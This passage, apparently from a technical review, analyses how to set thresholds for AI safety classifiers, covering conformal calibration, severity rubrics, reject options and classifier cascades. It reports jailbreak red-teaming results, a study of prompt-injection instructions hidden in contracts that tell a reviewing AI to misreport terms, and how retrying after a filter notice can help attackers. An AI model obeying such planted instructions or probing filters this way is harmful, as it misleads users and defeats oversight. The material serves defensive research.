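Some published guarantees need far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that the true false positive rate exceeds the target by at most √(log(2/δ)/2m), where m here is the number of benign examples. At 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, that margin is 1.4 percentage points, which is useless for a cap of 0.1%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million examples. The bound is loose because it must hold at every possible threshold at once. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free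 Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies when to hand a case to a simpler model, instead uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on an error rate given the number of errors in a sample. With no errors in 300 cases, the limit is 0.76% at 90% confidence. Applied to a false positive rate, this bound gives the same threshold as the order-statistic method.

All these guarantees assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future items. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. Three thousand benign prompts from one customer therefore provide much less assurance than the formula implies.

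### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data and covers more kinds of error. The operator defines a loss for each example, which can be anything up to a maximum B, as long as it never rises when the filter's setting λ becomes more cautious. With R(λ) the average loss on n calibration examples, the method picks the least cautious λ for which

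n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term treats the next, unseen item as if it had the worst possible loss. When the goal is to cap false positives, λ is the threshold, and the loss is 1 if the filter flags a benign example and 0 otherwise. The condition then becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where m is the number of calibration examples above the threshold.

This works if the calibration examples and the new item are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to come in any order. The new item is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The filter flags it only if it is among the top m + 1, which has probability (m + 1)/(n + 1).

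*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the probability is an average over both the new item and the choice of calibration data. In the running example with 10,000 benign examples, the method lets 9 exceed the threshold, compared with 10 for the obvious method and 4 for the order-statistic correction. Averaged over many calibration samples, the false positive rate is just under 0.1%, but about 46% of those samples produce a threshold whose true rate is above 0.1%. The method also has a smaller minimum sample, 999 benign examples for the 0.1% cap and 19 harmful ones for a 5% cap on misses.

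One experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows the same pattern. A model outlined polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% cap on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a large minority of splits must have exceeded the cap. An operator who recalibrates every week could reasonably accept this because the weeks average out, but one who sets a threshold once and keeps it for a year gets no such averaging and should prefer the order-statistic method.

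Either method is probably better than adjusting the scores and trusting the result. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compares conformal calibration with standard ways of making a language model's scores behave like probabilities, using a 1% target for false positives. Thresholds from the standard methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3 points when Claude supplied the scores, for a rate of about 4%. Conformal calibration stayed within the target on test data from the same source as the calibration data, where exchangeability is a fair assumption.

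The cap is harder to maintain on live traffic because topics drift and attackers change their methods. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting the calibration examples can preserve the cap if the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of item has become. Operators can't know this for attacks that don't exist yet, and caps do fail on new kinds of data.

### Paying for labels to stay under a limit

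Instead of relying on a sample collected before launch, the operator can keep an error rate down by checking some items as they arrive and learning from the answers. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study a hospital that sees patients one at a time. For each patient, the hospital either runs a test that reveals the true diagnosis or predicts the diagnosis from symptoms. The aim is to use as few tests as possible while keeping the share of wrong diagnoses below α at every point in time, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a filter, the test would be human review.

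The algorithm, SCOUT, fits a logistic model (a weighted sum of the symptoms, turned into a probability) to the test results so far. It tests a patient if the weighted sum is close to zero, where the diagnosis is most uncertain. The width of this range depends on α, with a margin for errors in the estimates of the model and the mix of patients. At first it tests nearly everyone. It runs more tests than a policy given the true model from the start, but the excess grows only with the square root of the number of patients. In simulations with caps of 5% and 10%, SCOUT's error rate started well below the cap and rose towards it without exceeding it. The policy given the true model often exceeded the cap because it was set to meet it exactly.

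SCOUT would be hard to use for a safety filter, partly because it caps all errors together. When only 0.01% of traffic is harmful, a filter that flags nothing is wrong 0.01% of the time, so it meets any higher cap without reviewing anything. Baharav and colleagues call separate limits for the two kinds of error a simple extension, but leave it to future work. SCOUT also has to test many patients at the start when the cap is strict. By their formula, at 95% confidence, it has to test at least the first 4,500 or so patients with a cap of 5%, and at least almost 20 million with a cap of 0.1%. It also assumes that patients keep coming from the same distribution, but attackers have no reason to keep their inputs the same.

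### Caps in the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show how this method works on a real product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They tuned the first prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for robustness. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question in a forbidden set. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for deployment.

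For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, the researchers introduced caps. The system had one threshold for requests and another for answers. They tried combinations of the two and kept the one that detected the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
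- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat queries
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals

This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with three caps and two thresholds.

To measure the effect on customers, they ran the system on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than without the classifiers. Nobody had labelled these conversations, but nearly all of them were presumably harmless. Anthropic's announcement of the work describes the increase as not statistically significant. That is a statement about the small sample more than about the filter. An increase of 0.38 points is 19 conversations, and if the classifiers caused all 19 refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. On the traffic in the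 running example, that is between 2,300 and 5,900 refusals a day. The sample is too small to establish that the increase on Claude.ai is below 0.5 points, the limit the researchers had used for WildChat. (The successor system, for which Cunningham and colleagues set a limit of 0.1% on WildChat, is the one with the 0.05% refusal rate.)

The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. To count as a success, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer and meet other conditions. However, the 4.4% is an average over attacks that software generated, and a human attacker looks for the ones that work. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people who had got past at least one question tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, one of them with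 a universal jailbreak. Participants got quicker feedback than a real attacker would, but the results still suggest that a limit on the average miss rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can get.

### What a cap leaves out

A limit on an error rate is easier to justify when it comes from a real constraint. If each flagged item goes to a human reviewer and the reviewers can handle 1,000 items a day, staffing sets the limit at about 0.1% on the running example. *ConformalGuard* makes the same point about analysts who check suspected phishing emails. The case is weaker when the limit is a round number that somebody thought users would tolerate. Tong and colleagues suggest that people with no limit in mind plot the two error rates against each other and pick a limit that looks reasonable. In the mass-killing example, they propose allowing up to 20% misses if political scientists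 want no more than 40% false alarms. That choice depends on an unstated judgement about the relative harm of the two errors.

Once the cap is in place, the threshold no longer depends on how much harm misses do or how common attacks are. A 0.1% cap gives the same threshold whether the filter detects insults or instructions to grow a virus. If an attack campaign raised the base rate in the running example from 0.01% to 1%, the threshold would stay at 3.09 and the filter would let through about 5,400 harmful exchanges a day. At that base rate, 3.09 is the best threshold only if a miss is slightly less bad than a false positive, which few people who agreed to the cap would accept.

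A cap on false positives is equally rigid when the classifier improves. Suppose better training moved the average harmful score from 3 to 4. Under the 0.1% cap, the miss rate would fall from 54% to 18%, but users would see just as many false refusals. An operator who considered one miss as bad as 1,000 false positives would reduce both error rates, cutting false positives from 1.2% to 0.5% and misses from 23% to 8%. Under a cap on misses, the whole improvement would go to reducing false positives for benign users.

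A cap on the average rate can also hide very high rates for a few people. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related WildChat queries, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from a standard benchmark of general knowledge, but 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemistry student could find the service close to unusable for coursework while the overall rate stayed under 0.5%. The researchers found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem may shrink as classifiers improve.

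An operator can set a separate cap for each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can satisfy several caps at once if the filter uses the most cautious setting that any of them requires. That setting can greatly reduce the number of harmful exchanges the filter catches. Suppose that in the running example a group of harmless chemistry users has scores centred on 1.5 instead of 0. Keeping their false positive rate at 0.1% with a single threshold for everyone would require raising the threshold to 4.59, where the filter catches only about 6 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Raising the threshold for chemistry questions alone would preserve detection elsewhere, but a chemical-weapons filter has to work on chemistry questions. Each group would also need its own 2,995 benign examples.

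## Setting the threshold at a written level of severity

A policy team can base the threshold on content, which a cap on false refusals doesn't reflect. The team writes down what mild, moderate and severe harm look like and decides which levels the filter should act on, for example moderate and above. It then uses a classifier whose score measures severity and sets the threshold at the score where moderate harm begins.

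### Why write the standard down

People can argue about a written standard more easily than about a number. A user who is told only that a request scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.65 has nothing to dispute. If the user is told that the request was blocked for seeking step-by-step instructions for violence, they can argue that it didn't ask for such instructions.

Microsoft publishes a standard of this kind for the filters it offers with its AI models. It describes four levels (safe, low, medium and high) for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The operator picks the lowest level that the filter should flag, and the default for text models is medium.

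Outsiders can find faults in a published standard. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message in which someone struggling after a friend's suicide asks for advice, so an operator who chooses the low setting will flag people looking for help. Instructions for an attack that could cause "individual or mass harm" count as medium-severity violence, while terrorist propaganda counts as high, so an operator who blocks only high-severity violence may let the instructions through. Microsoft's documentation also calls the low setting the "least restrictive", although it flags the most content. These faults are easy to fix once noticed, but a badly placed threshold on an unexplained score is much harder to notice.

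The operator can also change the policy without retraining the classifier. Ding and colleagues give the example of X, which allows labelled, consensual adult content that some Reddit communities restrict. If the score measures severity, both platforms could use the same classifier with different thresholds.

### What the levels measure

Published scales define severity differently. Microsoft defines it by the consequences of showing the content, but its scale ranks propaganda above attack instructions, which suggests that tone and endorsement also have a large effect on the rating. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, scores potential harm from 0 to 10: 1–3 for minor, reversible harm, 4–6 for irreversible harm short of death, and 7–10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. The levels in *BingoGuard* depend on seven features of a response, such as whether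 it discusses, explains or encourages the harmful act.

The rubric behind FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' guard model, mostly measures how explicit and complete a text is. A complete guide to violence and a complete guide to cracking software both get 90–100 points out of 100, though a scale based on consequences would put them far apart. The sentence "The service is very disappointing" gets 25–30 points, enough for a strict policy with a threshold of 20 to flag it. An operator who announces a policy of blocking moderate harm and above needs to publish the definitions too, because readers learn very little from the names of the levels.

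*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, scores harmful answers partly on how far they go beyond public documents. This is close to measuring the harm that a refusal would prevent, which the cost rule requires.

### How FlexGuard learns to score severity

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on two public datasets that label items only as safe or unsafe, so they had to create the severity scores themselves:

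1. They wrote rubrics for seven categories of harm, with five levels each: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Each level covers 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A large language model, acting as a judge, applied the rubric to each item and produced a category, a score and written reasons.
3. They rescaled the judge's score to agree with the dataset's label. A safe item gets 40% of the judge's score, which puts it between 0 and 40. An unsafe item gets 40 points plus 60% of the judge's score, which puts it between 40 and 100.
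4. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to reproduce the reasons, categories and scores.
5. They trained it further by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for the right category and −1 for a wrong one, plus 2 for a perfect score, falling in proportion to the error to −2 for the worst possible score.

The rescaling in step 3 changes what the scores mean. If the judge gives an unsafe item 50, in the middle of the moderate level, the rescaled score is 70, which is high. A score of 40 now corresponds to the boundary between the safe and unsafe labels in the original datasets, which other people assigned under other policies. The rescaling still raised the judge's agreement with human annotators by about two percentage points, so it probably corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

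Readers also can't assume that the calculation in FlexGuard's written reasons produced its score. In one published example, the model scores a description of torture at 94, which it explains as a base of 80 plus bonuses of 8, 3 and 3. The judge's rubric sets the base for extreme content at 90, which would have made the total 104. The model has learned to write something that looks like the rubric's calculation.

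### Fixed and calibrated thresholds

Ding and colleagues built the benchmark FlexBench to test whether a filter can follow a changing policy. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from public datasets, each assigned to one of the five levels. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are divided equally among the other four levels. The strict policy treats everything above benign as unsafe. The moderate policy also allows low-severity content, and the loose policy allows moderate-severity content as well.

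There are two ways to set FlexGuard's threshold for each policy. Rubric thresholds are the written boundaries between severity levels: 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Calibrated thresholds come from trying different values on a separate set of labelled items and keeping the one with the highest F1. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of harmful items caught. The table gives F1 as a percentage and includes Qwen3Guard, another guard model, for comparison.

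| | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| FlexGuard, calibrated thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, calibrated thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| **Responses** | | | | |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| FlexGuard, calibrated thresholds | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 80.3 |
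| Qwen3Guard, calibrated thresholds | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| **Flagging everything** | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 53.7 |

Using the written boundaries lowers performance by only about 1.5 points on average, so an operator who has no labelled examples or has just changed the policy can start with them.

An operator who calibrates the threshold can still publish "moderate harm and above" as the policy and use whichever number best reproduces it. The calibration labels came from annotators applying the same five levels, so calibration corrects for places where the model's scores differ from the annotators' reading of the rubric. The largest gain, from 77.0 to 82.4, was on responses under the loose policy. Step 3 may be the reason, because it gives at least 60 points to every unsafe item that the judge scored above about 33.

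### How other guard models coped with a change of policy

Ding and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels adapt badly when the definition of harm changes. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3Guard fell from 83.0 to 67.1 on prompts, even with retuned thresholds. *BingoGuard* supports this by showing that the probability of "unsafe" is only weakly correlated with how severe a response is. So does an experiment on FlexGuard's training, in which a version trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on prompts, compared with 81.8 for the full model. Removing only the reward for accurate scores reduced the average to 69.7.

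The fall in Qwen3Guard's F1 still exaggerates the problem. Half of the items are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 falls as unsafe items become rarer even if the error rates stay the same. A classifier that caught 83% of unsafe items and flagged 17% of safe ones would have an F1 of 83 under the strict policy and 71 under the loose one. Much of the 16-point drop could therefore come from the smaller share of unsafe items. FlexGuard's F1 fell only about 6 points with the same change, so its advantage on prompts looks real. On responses, Qwen3Guard did better under the loose policy than under the strict one.

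Some of the comparisons also seem unfair to the other models. WildGuard, another guard model, scored 54.55 on responses under the moderate policy after retuning, exactly the score a filter would get by flagging everything. It scored 77.5 with its ordinary verdicts, so the retuning evidently went wrong. Ding and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5, by giving them written instructions for each policy. As printed in the appendix, the strict and moderate instructions for prompts are identical, and so are the moderate and loose instructions for responses, so GPT-5 could hardly adapt to those changes in policy.

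Operators can also adapt Qwen3Guard to their tolerance for risk without tuning a threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three written levels, "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe", that they can enforce strictly or loosely. On FlexBench prompts under the loose policy, the loose setting scored 66.7, almost the same as the retuned threshold, while the strict setting scored 54.8.

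### Rare harm and disputed labels

A filter can have a high F1 on FlexBench and still fail on traffic where harm is rare. Retuning raised Llama Guard 3's F1 on prompts under the strict policy from 48.3 to 66.7, which is the score a filter would get by flagging every prompt. That setting would refuse every user on a live service.

FlexGuard's best score under the strict policy, 84.0, would also be a problem. If its precision and the share of harm it caught were both 84%, its false positive rate would be 16%. In the running example, the filter would flag about 160,000 benign exchanges a day while catching 84 harmful ones. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but if scoring errors pushed even 1% of benign exchanges over the threshold, the filter would flag 10,000 a day.

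A written severity level defines which items the filter should flag, but the operator still needs a cost ratio or a cap to decide how to trade false positives against false negatives. Maximising F1 on a half-harmful sample is a poor substitute, because the sample's base rate is 5,000 times that of the running example.

People also have to agree on which level an item belongs to. Ding and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 training items from scratch and compared their labels with the judge's. The labels matched on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. With GPT-5 as the judge, agreement was only about 52%, so capable models apply the same rubric quite differently. Agreement on the order of items was better, with a rank correlation above 0.8. Some disagreements are harmless, since confusing high with extreme changes no decision under any of the three policies.

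The labels in FlexBench may be less certain than they look. A language model proposed each label and annotators then checked it, which raised their speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. At 40 seconds an item, they probably accepted some doubtful labels.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) points out that two people can also use the same scale differently. For example, some use only the ends, and others put nearly everything in the middle. True severity can't be observed, so the researchers test raters against a reference, such as the yes-or-no verdicts of trained staff following guidelines. Items that a rater scores higher should be more likely to count as unsafe under the reference. An operator could run the same check on annotators, or on a model judge, before relying on their severity ratings. But it would show only that the ratings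 follow the guidelines, which could still be wrong about what is harmful.

### Combining severity with probability

An operator can't determine a classifier's confidence from a severity score. The instructions for FlexGuard's judge require a separate confidence value, but FlexGuard itself outputs only a category and a score. Under the instructions for prompts, the judge must choose the higher level when the wording is ambiguous, so the severity score partly reflects uncertainty.

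The cost rule can use both quantities if the classifier gives a probability for each level. Let p_k be the probability that an item belongs to harmful level k, H_k the harm of missing an item at that level, p_0 the probability that the item is benign, and C_FP the cost of a false positive. The filter should flag the item when

Σ p_k·H_k ≥ p_0·C_FP

The left side is the expected harm of letting the item through. Suppose that missing a low-severity item is a twentieth as bad as a false positive, and missing an extreme one is 1,000 times as bad. The table applies the rule to two requests, using the midpoint of each FlexGuard level to calculate an average severity score.

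| Request | Probabilities | Average severity score | Expected harm if allowed | Expected harm if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearwords to use on a neighbour | 90% low, 10% benign | 28 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| A question about growing a virus | 2% extreme, 98% benign | 12 | 20 | 0.98 |

With a severity threshold of 20, the operator would refuse the swearwords and answer the question about the virus. Minimizing expected harm would mean doing the opposite in both cases. Multiplying the probability by the 0–100 score wouldn't fix this, because the score for extreme content is only three times the score for low-severity content, whereas the harm in this example is 20,000 times as great. The operator has to estimate the harm at each level, which brings back the disputes about how harmful each kind of error is, but people can then argue about one written level at a time instead of an average over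 all misses.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) grades unsafe answers on a written scale that combines likelihood and severity. In the paper's summary of the scale, harm is "negligible" if its likelihood is extremely low, and "high" if the worst case is severe. An answer with a very small chance of contributing to a catastrophe fits both descriptions.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that scores each response separately for probability and severity. When an operator sets thresholds through the programming interface, the filter by default blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. The settings in Google's web console use probability alone. Blocking on either score catches unlikely but severe content, but it also means that a high severity score blocks a response however low its probability. With the values in the example above,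 expected harm would justify refusing a possibly extreme request only at a probability of about 0.1% or more. Google's rule has no minimum probability.

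## Using two thresholds, with a further check in between

A filter with a single threshold makes a final decision about every item, however uncertain the score. In the running example with the threshold at 2.27, an exchange that scores 2.3 has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the filter refuses it. An operator who can get a better judgement of that exchange doesn't have to choose between refusing it and letting it through. The operator can set two thresholds instead. The filter passes items below the lower threshold, flags items at or above the upper one, and sends the middle band between them to a further check, such as a slower classifier or a person. (A guard band, which moves a threshold to allow for known measurement error, has a different purpose.)

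### Chow's rule

Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should postpone a decision. Let d be the cost of a check, and suppose for now that the check is always right. As in the cost rule, the expected cost is p·C_FN for letting an item through and (1 − p)·C_FP for flagging it. The check is cheaper than both when

d / C_FN < p < 1 − d / C_FP

Chow gave both kinds of error the same penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class rule for this case. If an error has a penalty of 1 and a check has a penalty of c, an item goes to the check when p is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, every item is checked unless the classifier gives one class a probability above 80%. If c is above 0.5, a check is never worthwhile. The paper also points out that the probabilities need to be accurate only near the two thresholds, since an item above 80%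 gets the same decision at 88% as at 96%.

Suppose that in the running example a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, and a check is a hundredth as bad as a false positive. The middle band then covers probabilities from 0.001% to 99%, or scores from 0.73 to 6.10. Only about one harmful exchange in 1,000 scores above 6.10, so the upper threshold has almost no effect. When harm is rare and the check is perfect, the filter should check nearly everything it would otherwise refuse.

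Real checks make mistakes. If the check clears a share m of harmful items and flags a share f of benign ones, the expected cost of using it is

d + p·m·C_FN + (1 − p)·f·C_FP

The table compares a perfect check with one that clears 10% of harmful items and flags 1% of benign ones. The last column is a weighted total of errors and checks, in which one false positive counts as 1.

| Check | Middle band | Benign items checked per day | Benign items flagged | Harmful items caught | Total cost |
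|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 11,700 | 77 | 34,900 |
| Perfect | 0.73 to 6.10 | 232,000 | 0 | 99 | 3,500 |
| Fallible | 1.00 to 3.03 | 157,700 | 2,800 | 93 | 11,500 |

Because the check is fallible, the upper threshold falls from 6.10 to 3.03. An exchange that scores 3.03 is still 99% likely to be benign, but the filter should refuse it without a check. If the exchange is harmful, there is a one-in-ten chance that the check would clear it. Misses are serious enough here that this risk outweighs the benefit of sparing a benign user a refusal. An upper threshold is therefore useful mainly when the operator doesn't fully trust the check.

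Chow's rule, like the cost rule, needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead proposes choosing the two points on the ROC curve that minimise the total cost. Like the Gemini weights, this method needs labelled examples but not accurate probabilities.

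### The Gemini cascade

A cascade is a classifier that uses little compute followed by one that uses much more. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, a probe scores every request. The cascade lets a request through if its score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score reaches the upper one. A prompted Gemini model makes the final decision on the requests in between. Running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as running the language model, so nearly all of the cascade's compute goes to requests in the middle band.

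The researchers describe two ways to place the band. The simpler way is to extend it the same distance above and below the probe's ordinary threshold. They call this suboptimal because it ignores differences in cost between the items it sends on. The other way is to try many pairs of thresholds on the validation data and measure each pair's computing cost and weighted error, using the same weights that set the probe's single threshold. The operator then picks from the pairs with the lowest error for their cost.

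In the running example, widening a band of 1.36 to 3.09 by 0.3 on each side adds about 58,000 benign checks a day at the bottom and only about 650 at the top, so the two edges need separate attention. The lower edge determines how much the checks cost, while the upper edge determines how many items the filter refuses without a check. Even so, the gain from choosing them separately can be small. With the fallible check, a symmetric band around 2.27, from 1.00 to 3.54, has a total cost of about 12,500, compared with 11,500 for the best pair of thresholds.

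When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. That cascade probably had a narrower band between its thresholds, because sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all requests, if the 8% were of average length.

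The error bars are wide and overlap for most combinations, so the evidence that a cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. The researchers also drew the curve of cost against error from the test data, which makes its lowest point look slightly better than it should. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The case for the cascade is stronger on cost, since it seems to match the language model's accuracy while using it on a small share of requests.

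Sending more requests to the language model lowered the error at first, but past a certain point the error rose again, which suggests that the probe classifies requests with extreme scores more accurately than the language model does. The two classifiers also have different weaknesses. The selected probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed about twice as many of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers left its reasoning tokens out of the cost estimate.

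### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade has no upper threshold above which it refuses outright. A high first-stage score only sends the exchange to a further check. Applying Chow's rule gives nearly the same design when harm is rare and the check is reliable.

Cunningham and colleagues built an early version from two language models, the first about a third the size of the second. They set the first model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. They calibrated the second model to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. This amounts to a loose cap on misses at the first stage and a cap on false positives at the second. In the running example, no single threshold could satisfy both kinds of cap.

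The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic, but because it ran on everything, it still accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier it replaced, partly because the new second-stage classifier needed only a third as much as the old one.

To reduce the cost further, the researchers replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

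z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 and the final threshold is 0. If the classifier gives a logit of −4, the combined score is −0.7 and the exchange passes, but if it gives −2, the combined score is 0.2 and the system refuses the exchange. The probe can therefore outweigh a mildly negative classifier logit, which partly makes up for the missing upper threshold.

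| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the cascade of two language models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the extra compute at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

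Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation to 0.05%. Anthropic's announcement gives a larger drop, 87%, because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured for the original classifiers. Adding the probe seems to have raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

The evidence on robustness is more limited. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, where a serious vulnerability means an attack that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. With only one such event, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates for all the other systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert attackers outside the bounty programme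 found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### A second model compared with a stricter threshold

An operator with too many false positives could raise the classifier's confidence threshold or add a second model to check its flags. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) compares these options for AI systems that review contracts. One party can hide an instruction in a contract, for example telling the AI to report that the contract contains no service guarantees. The researchers prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to find such instructions. They then tried accepting only the flags in which Haiku was 95% confident and, separately, having the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 confirm each flag.

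The cascade with a second model had a false positive rate of 0.00% and caught 90.0% of the attacks, compared with 0.53% and 84.4% for the confidence threshold. The cascade cost about 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while using Opus for everything cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade.

A harmless instruction in the test contracts shows why. It asked any AI reviewing the contract to include the effective date in its summaries. Haiku flagged this 80% of the time, and still flagged it 65% of the time when the researchers required 95% confidence. Because Haiku gave most of these false positives high confidence scores, the stricter threshold removed few of them, and it also missed some real attacks that Haiku had caught before. Opus removed all of these false positives without losing any of the attacks that Haiku had caught. Raising a threshold only moves the filter along its ROC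 curve, but a second model can add information that the first one lacks.

The samples are small. The researchers' collection has 683 contracts, so a false positive rate of 0.53% is at most about four contracts, and a true rate of 0.4% could easily produce no false positives. The attacks were nine texts inserted into 60 contracts, so the difference in the share caught depends on very few wordings. Opus was also worse than Haiku at detecting another kind of attack, a false claim that lawyers had already settled the question. A cascade that requires Opus to confirm every flag can't catch more of these attacks than Opus does alone.

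### Milder responses in the middle band

The operator can also give items in the middle band a final response that is milder than a refusal, instead of checking them further. Suppose an answer from a weaker model is a tenth as bad for a benign user as a refusal, and leaves a fifth of the harm when the user is malicious. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, the expected loss is lowest when the filter switches to the weaker model at a score of 1.57 and refuses at 2.77. In one day, about 54,900 benign exchanges get the weaker answer and 2,800 get a refusal. The total loss is equivalent to about 22,600 false refusals, compared with 34,900 for the best single threshold.

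Anthropic uses a response of this kind for its most capable public models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and told the user. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. Biology requests later went to Opus 5. Fable's filter has no higher threshold for refusing requests on these topics, so all flagged requests go to Opus, though Opus's own safeguards may still block them.

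Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a cascade that triggers the cybersecurity fallback. A probe escalates traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, and a language model and the probe then jointly determine whether to block it. The classifiers triggered consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 offers attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. This aim is more modest than preventing all harm. By Elkan's definition, C_FN here is only the extra harm that Fable could do beyond what Opus could.

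A false positive can also affect benign users beyond one weaker answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation that switches to Opus stays there until the user switches back, and a file or search result that the user didn't write can trigger the switch. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, including those in biology, partly to discourage coordinated attacks. Fallback can also affect safety. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, falling back to older models made the whole system slightly worse on several measures because those models were less well aligned.

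Notifying users of the switch is fair to them, but it also reveals to an attacker that the last attempt triggered the filter. On its help page, Anthropic advises users that editing the message before retrying often works, and an attacker can follow the same advice.

Logging and alerts are milder still. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. OpenAI uses offline detection alongside its models' own refusals and its classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors for misalignment (harmful behaviour by the model itself) and triggers alerts after the fact. These responses can't stop a harmful answer, but they help when the harm builds up over time or the operator can still act against an account.

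### When both stages make the same mistake

In a cascade that only escalates, every harmful item that scores below the first threshold gets through, because it never reaches the second check. If the first stage misses 5% of harmful items and the second clears 10% of the rest, the cascade misses 14.5%, more than either stage would alone.

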